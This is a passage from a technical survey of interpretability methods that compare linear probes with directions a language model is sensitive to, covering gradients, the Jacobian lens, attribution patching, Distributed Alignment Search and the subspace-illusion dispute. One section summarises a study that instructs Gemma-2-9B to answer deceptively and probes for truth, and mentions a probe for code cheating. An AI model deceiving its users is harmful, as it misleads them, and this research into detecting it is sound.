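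The mean gradient suits the claim that steering along a direction pushes the output the same way on most inputs, while the covariance of the gradients suits the weaker claim that the output depends on the direction at all. The covariance's eigenvectors have no preferred sign, and a few inputs with very large gradients can dominate it. To prevent that dominance, Gao and colleagues scale every gradient to length one. They then keep the smallest subspace, of rank 2, 4, 8 or 16, that captures at least 90% of the squared length of the gradients on validation prompts.

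Closeness to an average gradient doesn't guarantee a good intervention either. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) compared learned feature directions with two mean differences, one computed from activations and the other from activation gradients. Closer alignment generally went with better detection of the feature, but alignment with the gradient mean difference had almost no relation to how well interventions worked.

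If the output consists of several numbers, the Jacobian J, which has one gradient per row, replaces g, and E[JᵀJ] replaces E[ggᵀ]. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, applied this to a network that estimates the direction a neutrino came from. One axis with no simple physical meaning dominated the averaged matrix, although sensitivity varied a lot between events. Features for signal quality, brightness and detector geometry could be decoded from the same 256 activations, but removing these features left the estimated direction almost unchanged, whereas replacing all 256 activations with their averages moved it by 56°. A second output, trained on the same frozen activations to predict the error of the first, did depend on the quality and brightness features.

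Comparing a probe with the model's sensitive directions is uninformative when the chosen output is very broad. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) used all the logits of Gemma-2-2B on general text and estimated that the middle layer has about 1,990 sensitive directions out of a possible 2,304. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 545 to more than twice the possible maximum. If it is roughly correct, almost any probe direction overlaps with directions the model is sensitive to.

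### Attribution and its failures

The gradient measures sensitivity, the effect of a small change of fixed size. Attribution multiplies the gradient by a change that actually occurs. Suppose y = 2h₁ − h₂ and the activations for two prompts differ by (0.1, 3). The output is more sensitive to h₁, but h₁ contributes only 0.2 to the difference in output between the prompts, while h₂ contributes −3. For a unit direction u, the attribution is the slope along u times the change along u, or (g·u)(Δh·u), where g is the gradient and Δh is the difference in activations.

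In activation patching, one runs the model on one prompt, replaces part of the activation with its value from another prompt, and records the change in output. This needs a separate run for every part replaced. Attribution patching approximates these changes by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two activations. This gives an estimate for every coordinate at once, so the method needs only two forward runs and one backward run in total.

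Sarkar and Deka checked attribution patching's estimates on 1,000 SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. The rank correlation with exact patching, which the method is designed to approximate, was 0.84 overall and above 0.95 among the top 5% of features. The estimates predicted the effects of ablation much less well, with a correlation of 0.36 for setting features to zero and 0.19 for setting them to their mean.

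All these estimates assume that the gradient stays the same over the whole change. Integrated gradients relaxes this assumption by averaging the gradients at small steps along the straight line from the starting activation to the final one. Each coordinate's attribution is its average gradient multiplied by its total change. With enough steps, the attributions add up to the true change in output. The table shows two simple cases, with attributions summed over coordinates.

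| Output | Change in activation | True change in output | Using gradient at start | Using gradient at end | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(h, 1) | 0 to 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| h₁h₂ | (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In the first case, the output saturates once h reaches 1, so the gradient at the end is zero even though h affects the output. In the second, the function is curved because each coordinate's effect depends on the other. Integrated gradients handle both cases, but they need a backward pass for every step, the result depends on the starting activation, and the line between the two activations may pass through points that the network never reaches.

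A single gradient is enough when the map from activation to output is close to linear. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) studies how GPT-2 chooses between two names in a sentence, and differentiates the attention scores that certain components use to pick a name. Those scores are computed from the activation by a normalisation and a matrix multiplication, so the gradient approximates the effects of both large and small changes well.

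The gradient can't identify sensitive directions for some outputs, such as the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original prediction. The KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so its slope at the original activation is zero in every direction. Finding sensitive directions then requires the second derivative, or curvature. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates it to decide which directions to delete when compressing a model. Among changes that distorted the activations equally, those along directions with higher estimated curvature generally moved the predictions more.

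A gradient can also be large along a direction that never varies in real data. If y = h₂ + 50h₃ but h₃ is zero for every real input, the gradient points almost exactly along h₃, which contributes nothing to y. Multiplying the slope along a direction by the standard deviation of the activations along it removes such cases. This is especially important when comparing gradients with unregularised probes, which also tend to give large weights to directions with little variation. Without this scaling, the gradient and the probe can overlap on coordinates that play no part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

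### Early methods and the lesson about baselines

Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) found sensitive directions using almost no data. Their method, observable propagation, represents a margin, such as the logit for "she" minus the logit for "he", as a vector n over the vocabulary and propagates it back through the model's weights. If a component multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the margin is n·(Wx), which equals (Wᵀn)·x, so Wᵀn is the input direction that the margin depends on. They replaced most nonlinear parts of the network with their gradients, but held fixed the attention pattern, which sets how much each token draws on every other token. The method therefore misses directions that affect the margin by changing the attention pattern.

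In GPT-Neo-1.3B, a direction for "she" versus "he" had a cosine of 0.966 with one for occupations stereotyped as female (such as "nurse") versus male (such as "engineer"), which suggests that the model uses much the same gender information for both. For pronouns, projections onto the directions from observable propagation and from a regression probe tracked the model's own margin equally well (r² = 0.945), and the mean difference did slightly worse (0.899). For politicians' parties, r² was 0.43 for observable propagation, 0.30 for the probe and 0.06 for the mean difference. But the probes and mean differences came from only 60 prompts, so the comparison mainly shows the advantage of a method that needs little data.

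Other researchers looked for sensitive directions in GPT-2 by moving activations along different directions and measuring the KL divergence between the original and changed predictions. They found that replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction changed the predictions much more than a random step of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that much of this gap came from the choice of random steps, not from SAE errors being unusually harmful. The random steps were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim instead drew pairs of random vectors from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and stepped along the difference between them. In layer 6, these steps changed the predictions about as much as the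 SAE errors did, though the match was less close in some other layers.

A second finding had a similar flaw. Moving from one real activation towards another had seemed to affect GPT-2 more than moving towards a random vector with matched covariance. Both moves subtract the original activation, which is damaging in itself. When Lee and Heimersheim instead moved along the difference between two other activations, real and random pairs had nearly the same effect.

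*Features that Make a Difference* (2024) nevertheless found that from layer 3 onward, the slope of GPT-2's prediction error was larger along differences between real activations than along covariance-matched random directions. It measured the slope at a point, whereas Lee and Heimersheim took steps up to 101 units long, in a layer where two real activations are about 82 units apart on average. Their curves also start flat and rise only later, so slopes near the origin may not predict the effect of large steps. In either kind of experiment, a direction should count as unusually sensitive only if it has a larger effect than random directions with the same covariance as the activations.

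### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) computes a mean gradient for every token in the vocabulary. Its method, the Jacobian lens, works on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. The method has five steps.

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the residual stream at the chosen layer.
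2. Use backpropagation to find how the final residual stream, at the same position and all later ones, changes with the recorded vector. This gives a Jacobian matrix.
3. Average the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, to get one matrix J for the layer.
4. Multiply J by the unembedding matrix W, which turns the final residual stream into logits. Each row of WJ is a direction for one token. Apart from a final normalisation, it is the mean gradient of that token's logit, now or later in the text.
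5. To read an activation h, compute Jh, normalise it, multiply by W, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word isn't in the prompt. Swapping the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions changes the answer to "6". Gurnee and colleagues average gradients in the lens because they want directions that make a word more likely in general, not only in one prompt. As a result, any effect that changes sign between contexts cancels out.

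They also compared the lens with a simple probe, the difference between mean activations. For 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the spider, they computed the average activation for prompts that imply the same intermediate answer, minus the average over all intermediate answers. They then approximated this mean difference as a combination of at most 25 lens directions. The approximation captured only 10–15% of the squared length (a cosine of about 0.3 to 0.4). Swapping that part for the corresponding part of another concept changed the model's answer as intended in 61% of cases, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's lens components fixed, the rate fell to 6%. Most of a mean difference's effect can therefore come from the part that overlaps with the sensitive directions, even when the overlap is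 modest.

The lens doesn't find everything the model uses. In one experiment, swapping "Spanish" for "French" along the lens directions changed the famous author the model named for a Spanish passage from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black".

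To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues use (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, the same formula as for regularised probes. Here Δμ is the average activation just before the model would produce the word, minus the average over all words. They justify this with Stein's lemma, which applies when the activations are Gaussian and the output y depends on nothing else:

E[∇y] = Σ⁻¹Cov(h, y).

The right-hand side is the least-squares probe for y, so under these conditions a probe trained to predict the model's own output points exactly along the mean gradient. A probe for a human label can still point in a different direction, because the label and the output are different variables. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the probe for the concept was (1, −0.9), while a probe for the output y = h₂ would be (0, 1), which is the gradient. Real activations are not Gaussian and the output also depends on other positions,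 but for single-token concepts the formula worked about as well as the Jacobian lens for both reading and swapping concepts.

### The lens and a probe on Minerva-7B

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared the lens with a trained probe on Minerva-7B, a language model trained mostly on Italian and English. They introduced falsehoods about 25 facts in five ways and examined 29 wrong answers to see whether the model still held the truth internally. The lens succeeded if the correct token ranked in the top ten at any layer from 19 to 29. The probe, a logistic classifier trained on 640 prompts about other facts, succeeded if it flagged the prompt as containing a falsehood. They also tried the logit lens, an older method that applies the unembedding matrix without the Jacobian.

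| Method | Layers | Successes (of 29) | p-value against the Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 19–29 | 25 | – |
| Logit lens | 19–29 | 21 | 0.125 |
| Probe, same range of layers | 28 | 14 | 0.013 |
| Probe, best layer | 10 | 18 | 0.118 |

The lens did better than the probe, but the difference was not significant at the probe's best layer. The two methods also do different tasks, since the lens is used to find the correct name among the top ten tokens and the probe is used to detect false premises. The probe raised false alarms on 4 or 5 of 20 prompts with true premises, but Davide and Collovà give no such rate for the lens.

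They then took 25 cases in which the lens had identified the truth but the model had stated the falsehood. Removing the lens direction for the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of them, while removing the probe direction restored none. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lens direction was specific to the false word in each prompt, and removing it in late layers makes that word harder to produce. The probe direction was the same for every fact and contained nothing about which name was right. Removing the logit-lens direction worked about as well as removing the Jacobian one (12 and 13 restorations by an automatic check), so the averaged gradients were not essential to the result.

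### Ranking features by probe and by gradient

The most direct comparison of a probe with gradients comes from Tiwari and colleagues, who used an SAE with 16,384 features to put both on the same scale. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true. They computed the probe direction w by regressing layer 20 activations on the truth labels, which makes it a pattern rather than a filter. It separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

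They had rejected a logistic probe because its most important features depended on the penalty. Its top-30 feature lists with no penalty and with the strongest penalty tested had a Jaccard index (shared features divided by all features on either list) of only 0.07, although training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher.

If dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i, the probe ranking uses |w·dᵢ|. The gradient ranking uses the average absolute slope of the True/False margin with respect to the feature's activation, which by the chain rule is the average of |g·dᵢ|. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents slopes of opposite sign from cancelling. The overlap between the two rankings was far above chance but small. The top 16 features in each ranking had 2 in common, the top 100 had 12 and the top 200 had 22, compared with 0.02, 0.61 and 2.44 expected by chance. The rank correlation over all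 features was 0.10.

Tiwari and colleagues then ablated groups of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists (shared features) flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for features high only on the probe list and 1% for random features. Ablating 54 shared features flipped 27%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from general breakdown. The three groups kept the same order in five repetitions with new seeds and data samples, averaging 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0% for groups of 23 features. When they chose features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with shared features flipping 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipping 8.5%.

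A further comparison added features chosen in other ways. All groups again had 16 features, and the results are averages over five seeds.

| What was ablated | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware selection | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Features high on both lists | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Top features by probe alignment | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Top features by gradient | 5.4 | 0.06 |
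| Random features | 0.8 | 0.002 |

The activation-aware selection picks the features that contribute most to the probe's output, based on both how strongly each one fires and how well it aligns with the probe. It flipped the most answers, even though it used no gradients. Removing the entire probe direction flipped about the same share, 18.1%. The probe direction in this experiment therefore does affect the model's behaviour, but alignment alone failed to identify the responsible features.

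The gradient ranking failed in the same way. Its top features flipped no more answers than the probe's, probably because the ranking measures sensitivity and ignores whether a feature is active on these prompts. Tiwari and colleagues didn't test an attribution ranking, which would multiply the gradient by the activation. The 12% overlap is therefore between two lists that both predict behaviour poorly. A better list of the features the model uses might overlap more or less with the probe's.

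In a test on 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take this imbalance as a sign that the features carry a truth signal. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so there were few "False" answers to flip. The ablation flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, a much smaller difference than in the raw counts. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33%.

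SAE features suit such a comparison only if the SAE preserves the probe's signal. Tiwari and colleagues tried the same analysis on a probe for cheating in computer code, but the SAE reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's output. Ablating the probe's top SAE features hardly changed its predictions on the real activations.

### Recovering known directions

Nobody knows the true set of sensitive directions in a real model, so Sarkar and Deka tested attribution over SAE features on an artificial model. It had 64 coordinates and 500 features, of which 50 affected the output. They trained SAEs of eight sizes and counted one of these 50 causal directions as recovered if its cosine similarity with a selected SAE feature was high enough. They recovered none of the 50 in any of the 24 runs, even with a threshold of 0.3.

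This result is worse than chance, so it is weak evidence about attribution. In 64 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine above 0.3 about 0.8% of the time, so ten randomly chosen features should produce about four matches with the 50 causal directions. A score of zero suggests that the SAEs had not learned the features or that the selection step returned almost nothing, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Sarkar and Deka conclude that attribution finds features whose activity matters to the output, but not the causal directions.

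Attribution did much better on a task in a real model. Earlier researchers had identified 56 SAE features that a small language model, Pythia-70m, uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. When Sarkar and Deka computed attributions on prompts from that task, the top 5% of features included 55 of the 56. On general text, recall fell to 4%, so the gradients must come from prompts on which the model is doing the task.

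## Finding sensitive directions by intervention

A gradient predicts the effect of a small change in the activation. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, researchers make a larger change and record the result. They replace activation values from one input, the base, with values from another, the source. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RAVEL* that most values one could write into an activation never occur on any input, which is a reason to copy the new values from a real input.

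To swap along a unit direction u, one computes

new activation = h_base + (h_source·u − h_base·u)u.

The resulting activation has the source's projection onto u and matches the base in every direction perpendicular to u. For a subspace, one does the same along each vector in an orthonormal basis.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a tiny network that computes "A and B" for two inputs coded 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input by 20°, and its output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, where a positive value means "yes". With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying A from the source should change the answer from "no" to "yes" if the network represents A as a separate variable.

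The hidden activations are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Swapping the coordinate h₁ gives (0.60, 0.94) and an output of −0.26, which is still "no". Swapping along u = (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60, 1.28) and an output of 0.08, which is "yes". The network therefore represents A separately, but along a direction that mixes both coordinates.

### Distributed Alignment Search

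In a real network nobody knows the direction in advance. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds it by training.

1. Write the hypothesis as a small program that solves the task and computes the variable of interest on the way.
2. Draw pairs of base and source inputs. Run the program on the base, but with the variable set to its value for the source. The program's answer is the target.
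3. Choose a layer, a position and a rank k, and start with k random perpendicular unit directions. (Geiger and colleagues train a whole rotation matrix and swap some of the rotated coordinates, which is equivalent.)
4. Run the network on both inputs, swap the base's activation along the k directions, and let the network finish.
5. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives the target answer a high probability. Adjust the directions by gradient descent, leaving the network's own weights fixed.
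6. On new pairs, count how often the swap produces the target answer. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA.

Like a probe, DAS needs labels for the concept, but it is scored on whether the network's answer changes as the label implies rather than on whether the label is predicted correctly. The two methods can still find similar directions. For example, the ridge probe directions of Emneby and colleagues were within 30° of those found by DAS.

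The IIA of a DAS subspace depends on its rank. Geiger and colleagues trained small networks to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. In the first layer of a 16-neuron network, IIA rose from 0.88 to 1.00 as they enlarged the swapped subspace from one dimension to eight. Swapping individual neurons reached at most 0.73, where chance is 0.5. These scores come from the best of three runs on the training pairs, so they measure fit rather than generalisation. Swapping the whole activation at a point that all information must pass through makes the network give the source's answer, whatever concept is being tested. A DAS subspace is therefore a fair reference for a probe only if its rank is stated, and preferably if that rank is the same as the probe's.

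Wu, Geiger and colleagues made the rank trainable in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). Their method, Boundless DAS, puts a soft boundary between the rotated coordinates it swaps and those it keeps, and sharpens the boundary during training. They tested it on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model prompted to output whether a price lay between two bounds. Programs that check the price against one or both bounds reached an IIA at or above 0.85, the model's accuracy on the task. Programs that compute the midpoint of the bounds, or treat the bounds as one unit, peaked at about 0.72.

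A score of 0.72 is less impressive when compared with the baseline. With a random rotation, the successful programs scored about 0.50 and the unsuccessful ones about 0.60, because many of the unsuccessful programs' swaps leave the correct answer unchanged. The successful programs therefore beat their baseline by about 0.35 and the unsuccessful ones by about 0.12. Wu and colleagues also report the best of three seeds, which makes sense when looking for the best possible alignment but hides how much the directions vary between runs.

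DAS can also exploit structure that did not come from training. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that performed at chance on the matching task. It could raise IIA in networks whose hidden layers were orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, but not in small networks.

*RAVEL* is a benchmark for how well such subspaces generalise and how specific they are. To test whether a subspace holds a city's continent, for example, Huang and colleagues replace its value with the value from a prompt about Tokyo. The model should then continue "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still continue "People in Paris speak" with "French". One score measures how often the intended attribute changes, and another measures how often the other attributes stay the same. The test uses either cities absent from training or new prompt wordings. Of the methods they compared on Llama2-7B,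 a form of DAS trained on both requirements performed best. Ordinary DAS is not trained to preserve the language unless the training pairs include questions about it.

Even a perfect IIA doesn't establish what a subspace contains. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when a single word differs, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace for "the first word entails the second" with an IIA of 1.00. Inside it, they found a smaller subspace for the identity of one word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98, so the larger subspace encoded the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. The same search in the matching network found no such subspace (IIA of 0.50 to 0.51), so that network seems to store the relation itself.

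### Subspaces trained to do damage

Another procedure trains a subspace on the model's output without swapping anything. It ablates the subspace on every run and adjusts the directions until removing them does the most harm. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, use such a subspace to study calendar dates and call it DAS. They describe the training as minimising the model's error under ablation, which would find the subspace that is safest to remove. But in their theory they define the target as the subspace with the largest ablation effect, and removing the one they found cut accuracy to zero, so they must have maximised the error instead.

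A subspace can be essential to the output without carrying the variable in question. Suppose the output is y = h₁h₂, where h₁ is +1 or −1 depending on the correct answer and h₂ is 10 for every input. Ablating either coordinate reduces y to zero. Swapping h₁ between inputs with different answers flips the sign of y, while swapping h₂ has no effect because h₂ is always 10. Training a subspace to maximize the damage from ablation therefore doesn't distinguish the two coordinates, but DAS selects h₁ because it trains on the effects of swaps.

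To first order, ablating along u changes the output by −(g·u)(h·u), where g is the gradient, and swapping along u changes it by (g·u)(h_source·u − h_base·u). Any part of the activation that is constant across inputs contributes to the ablation estimate but cancels in the swap estimate. The constant part doesn't affect a probe's direction either, because the probe's offset absorbs it. So a probe can have almost no overlap with a damage-trained subspace even though the model uses the concept along the probe's direction. Setting the subspace to its average value instead of zero removes this particular problem, and in the example it would leave y unchanged for h₂.

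Damage-trained subspaces are useful for finding what a model needs to perform a given task, but they are a poor guide to where it represents a particular variable.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe a weakness of DAS in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. A swap works only if the base and the source differ along the direction and moving the activation along it affects the output. A direction can get each of these properties from a different, unrelated coordinate.

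Suppose h₁ tracks the concept, with a value of −1 in the base and +1 in the source, but no later layer uses it. The other coordinate, h₂, affects the output but is 0 for both inputs. Makelov and colleagues would call h₁ disconnected and h₂ dormant. Swapping either coordinate alone, or the whole activation, leaves the output unchanged. Swapping along the diagonal, u = (0.71, 0.71), does change it. The projections onto u are −0.71 for the base and 0.71 for the source, so the swap adds 1.41u, or (1, 1), to the base activation. This moves it from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), making h₂ nonzero.

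The probe direction is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0, 1), so their overlap is correctly zero. But the DAS direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the probe, entirely because of the first coordinate, which has no effect on the output. This overlap could easily mislead someone comparing DAS with a probe.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John giving milk to someone, the model names Mary as the recipient. Earlier research had traced how it does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8, which expands 768 numbers to 3,072 and projects them back to 768, contributes almost nothing. The projection discards at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, so those dimensions are disconnected.

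They trained one DAS direction for the position signal inside this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both on sentences with new names and templates. The table gives the average percentage drop in the correct name's margin over the wrong one, followed by the percentage of answers that flipped. A drop above 100% means the model now favours the wrong name on average.

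| What was swapped | Residual stream: drop | Residual stream: flipped | MLP: drop | MLP: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 123.6 | 54.8 | −8 | 0.0 |
| DAS direction | 140.7 | 74.8 | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Its connected part | 127.5 | 63.1 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Its disconnected part | 13.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0 |

In the residual stream, the effect survives when the disconnected part is gone. In the MLP, most of it disappears, and swapping the entire MLP activation has the opposite effect. (No direction in the residual stream is wholly disconnected, so for that column "connected" means the 192 dimensions that three of the name-copying heads use to direct their attention.)

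Two further results support this reading. The residual-stream direction has a cosine of 0.78 with the gradient of those heads' attention scores, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, so two quite different methods give similar directions there. And when Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction in it with an even stronger effect, so the existence of such a direction can't be evidence of what the MLP has learned.

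### The reply and what remains disputed

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), most of whom had worked on DAS, object to the word "illusion". They consider such directions facts about the geometry of a network, which a good method should discover.

They also use a toy network from the original paper to argue that the test rejects good directions. For an input x, the network's hidden layer is (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third coordinate, h₃, carries the signal, but the connected part of its direction, the part along the output weights (0, 2, 1), is only (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping h₃ from input 5 into input 1 raises the output from 1 to 5, but when Wu and colleagues swap along the connected part, the output rises only to 1.8. This is 20% of the full effect, so h₃ would count as an illusion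 under the test.

The 20% comes from leaving the connected part at its reduced length of 0.45. A proper swap along a direction uses a unit vector, here (0, 0.89, 0.45), which gives an output of 5, the full effect. The toy network still doesn't support the test, because the diagonal between h₁ and h₂, which is supposed to be illusory, has the same connected part and also passes. Because the output is a single number, the network has only one connected direction, so the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in this example are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions exchange roles.

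The dispute about GPT-2 is more substantial. Wu and colleagues reproduced the pattern, flipping about 70% of answers by intervening on the residual stream and 4% by intervening on the MLP, and they read the 4% as a failure to find anything. They consider the drop in margin misleading, because a model that moves from 50.5% to 50.25% confidence loses half its margin with no meaningful change in behaviour. Their warning about the metric is fair, but it fits this case poorly because GPT-2 starts with average odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name, so losing nearly half the margin (on a logarithmic scale) is a large change. Makelov and colleagues add that several components normally share the position signal, and three with an effect of this size would together reverse the answer.

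The criticism is stronger for a second task, recalling facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that the hypothesis then amounts to "give the source's answer", which many directions could satisfy without generalising.

Neither side has a definition of the true mechanism that would settle the dispute. The MLP might contain two pathways that both carry the position signal and normally cancel out, in which case the diagonal swap would separate two real pathways. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because their argument predicts such directions in every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all of them took part. The random-weights result favours their view. When comparing a DAS direction with a probe, how the direction decomposes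 matters more than what it is called. If the probe overlaps mainly with the disconnected part of the direction, the overlap is not evidence that the model uses what the probe reads.

### Activations the network never produces

The diagonal swap ends at (0, 1), but h₂ is zero for every real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, treat this as one case of a general problem, which is that a combination of parts copied from real inputs can be unrealistic. If a class of activations fills a circle of radius 1 around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues examined mean-difference interventions, SAE reconstructions and Boundless DAS in language models. All three produced activations that differed from natural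 ones more than samples of natural activations differ from each other.

An intervention that leaves the natural range is harmless if the later layers are unaffected by the change. For example, if they use only the sign of a coordinate, moving it from 2 to 5 doesn't change the output, even though it can create a combination of values that never occurs naturally. Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim being made, because a change that cancels out by the final layer doesn't affect a claim about the output but may invalidate a claim about a layer in between.

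The harmful cases involve units that natural inputs don't activate. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three hidden units that each pass on only positive values. It answers class A when the sum of their outputs is positive. Each of the two kinds of class A input activates one of the first two units, and class B inputs activate none of the three. Adding the mean difference between the classes to class B activations changes the answer to A. But for one of the two kinds of class B input, the whole effect comes from the third unit, which no natural input activates, so the changed answer confirms the hypothesis through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

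Such an edit may also have effects that the test doesn't reveal. In an extended version of the network, the third unit also contributes to a class C. The edited activation still gives A when a separate context signal is below 0.75, but it gives C when the signal is, for example, 0.8. No natural input gives C at that level. An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss this effect.

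As a remedy, they test a second term in the DAS loss. For each swap, they average natural activations from inputs that already have the intended combination of variable values, then penalise the swapped activation's distance from this average. On the Alpaca task, a small weight on this term brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. On artificial data with two known features, training on a version of this term instead of the usual DAS loss cut the mismatch with the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 0.99 with either loss. The directions found with the new term also transferred better to classes outside the training set.

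The transfer result is the best reason to use the term, but it comes only from the artificial data. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller mismatch reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out. The term also penalises both harmless and harmful departures.

### When the subspace holds a different concept

A swap can work through a pathway the model ordinarily uses and still mislead researchers about which concept the subspace represents. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, presented at ICML in 2026, applied DAS to three language models that judged whether arithmetic statements were correct. It found an apparent "arithmetic truth" subspace that could steer wrong answers towards right ones. On held-out samples, however, a probe trained to decode the truth from the subspace performed at chance, while a probe trained to decode the model's own answer was perfect,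 so the subspace held the answer the model was about to give.

Truth and the model's answer are easy to confuse because they coincide whenever the model is right. A swap that carries over the answer "correct" then has the same effect as one that carries over the fact of being correct. In many DAS experiments, researchers keep only inputs the model handles correctly, as Huang and colleagues generally do, because they want to explain its successes. No remaining examples can then separate the two variables. The chance-level result implies that the model's answers did not predict the truth on the held-out samples, which is necessary for telling the two apart.

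The models did better when they wrote out their reasoning first, and they did so by bypassing the subspace. A probe that didn't overlap with this subspace would therefore be no worse as a truth probe, because the DAS direction would be the one with the wrong label.

### Checking an intervention-derived direction

Before using a DAS direction u to judge a probe, one should check how much swaps along u change the activation. A swap always gives a natural projection onto u, so checking that projection can't show whether the edited activation is unnatural. In the diagonal example, only h₂ takes an unnatural value. The check should therefore cover the part of the activation that later layers use, and compare edited activations with natural ones from the class they are meant to match.

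The directions also need testing on new entities and new wordings, including inputs where the concept and the model's answer disagree. IIA is hard to interpret without a baseline from random subspaces of the same rank. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) uses this baseline and a second one for swaps that succeed without the proposed mechanism, and reports only the margin above both. It also keeps the alignment linear, citing a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that unrestricted nonlinear maps can align any network with any algorithm.

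Testing an intervention on unrelated tasks shows whether its effect is specific. For swaps, *RAVEL* tests whether other attributes stay the same. For ablation, Fadnavis and colleagues measured the damage on 240 prompts unrelated to dates. The average loss was about a thirteenth of the 42-point loss on the date task, so their subspace was largely but not entirely specific to dates.

Finally, one should swap the connected part, the disconnected part and the whole activation separately, as Makelov and colleagues did. They recommend working in the residual stream, where later layers at a position receive everything earlier layers wrote there, so a swap is less likely to create a pathway that bypasses the normal one. If the subspace has more than one dimension, one should also test each direction in it separately, because a probe may overlap only with a direction that contributes nothing to the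 swap's effect.

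## Measuring overlap against the right baseline

We can compare a probe direction with a direction the model is sensitive to by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which for unit vectors is their dot product. The square of the cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, so a cosine of 0.1 means a share of 1%. If either direction has an arbitrary sign, as eigenvectors do, only the absolute value of the cosine matters.

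A cosine of 0.1 between a probe direction and a direction the model is sensitive to may be far above what we'd expect by chance or well within that range, depending on how we define chance. We also can't infer from it how much the probe direction contributes to the output.

### Principal angles and the overlap score

Two subspaces of dimension k have k principal angles between them, which Camille Jordan first described in the nineteenth century. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on.

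1. Find k perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace, and make them the columns of two matrices, U and V.
2. Compute UᵀV, a k × k table of dot products between the two sets of vectors.
3. Compute the singular values of this table, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₖ. These are the cosines of the principal angles.
4. Take the arccosine of each one to get the angles.
5. Average the squared cosines to get the overlap score. Adding up the squares of all entries in UᵀV and dividing by k gives the same number, written ‖UᵀV‖²/k.

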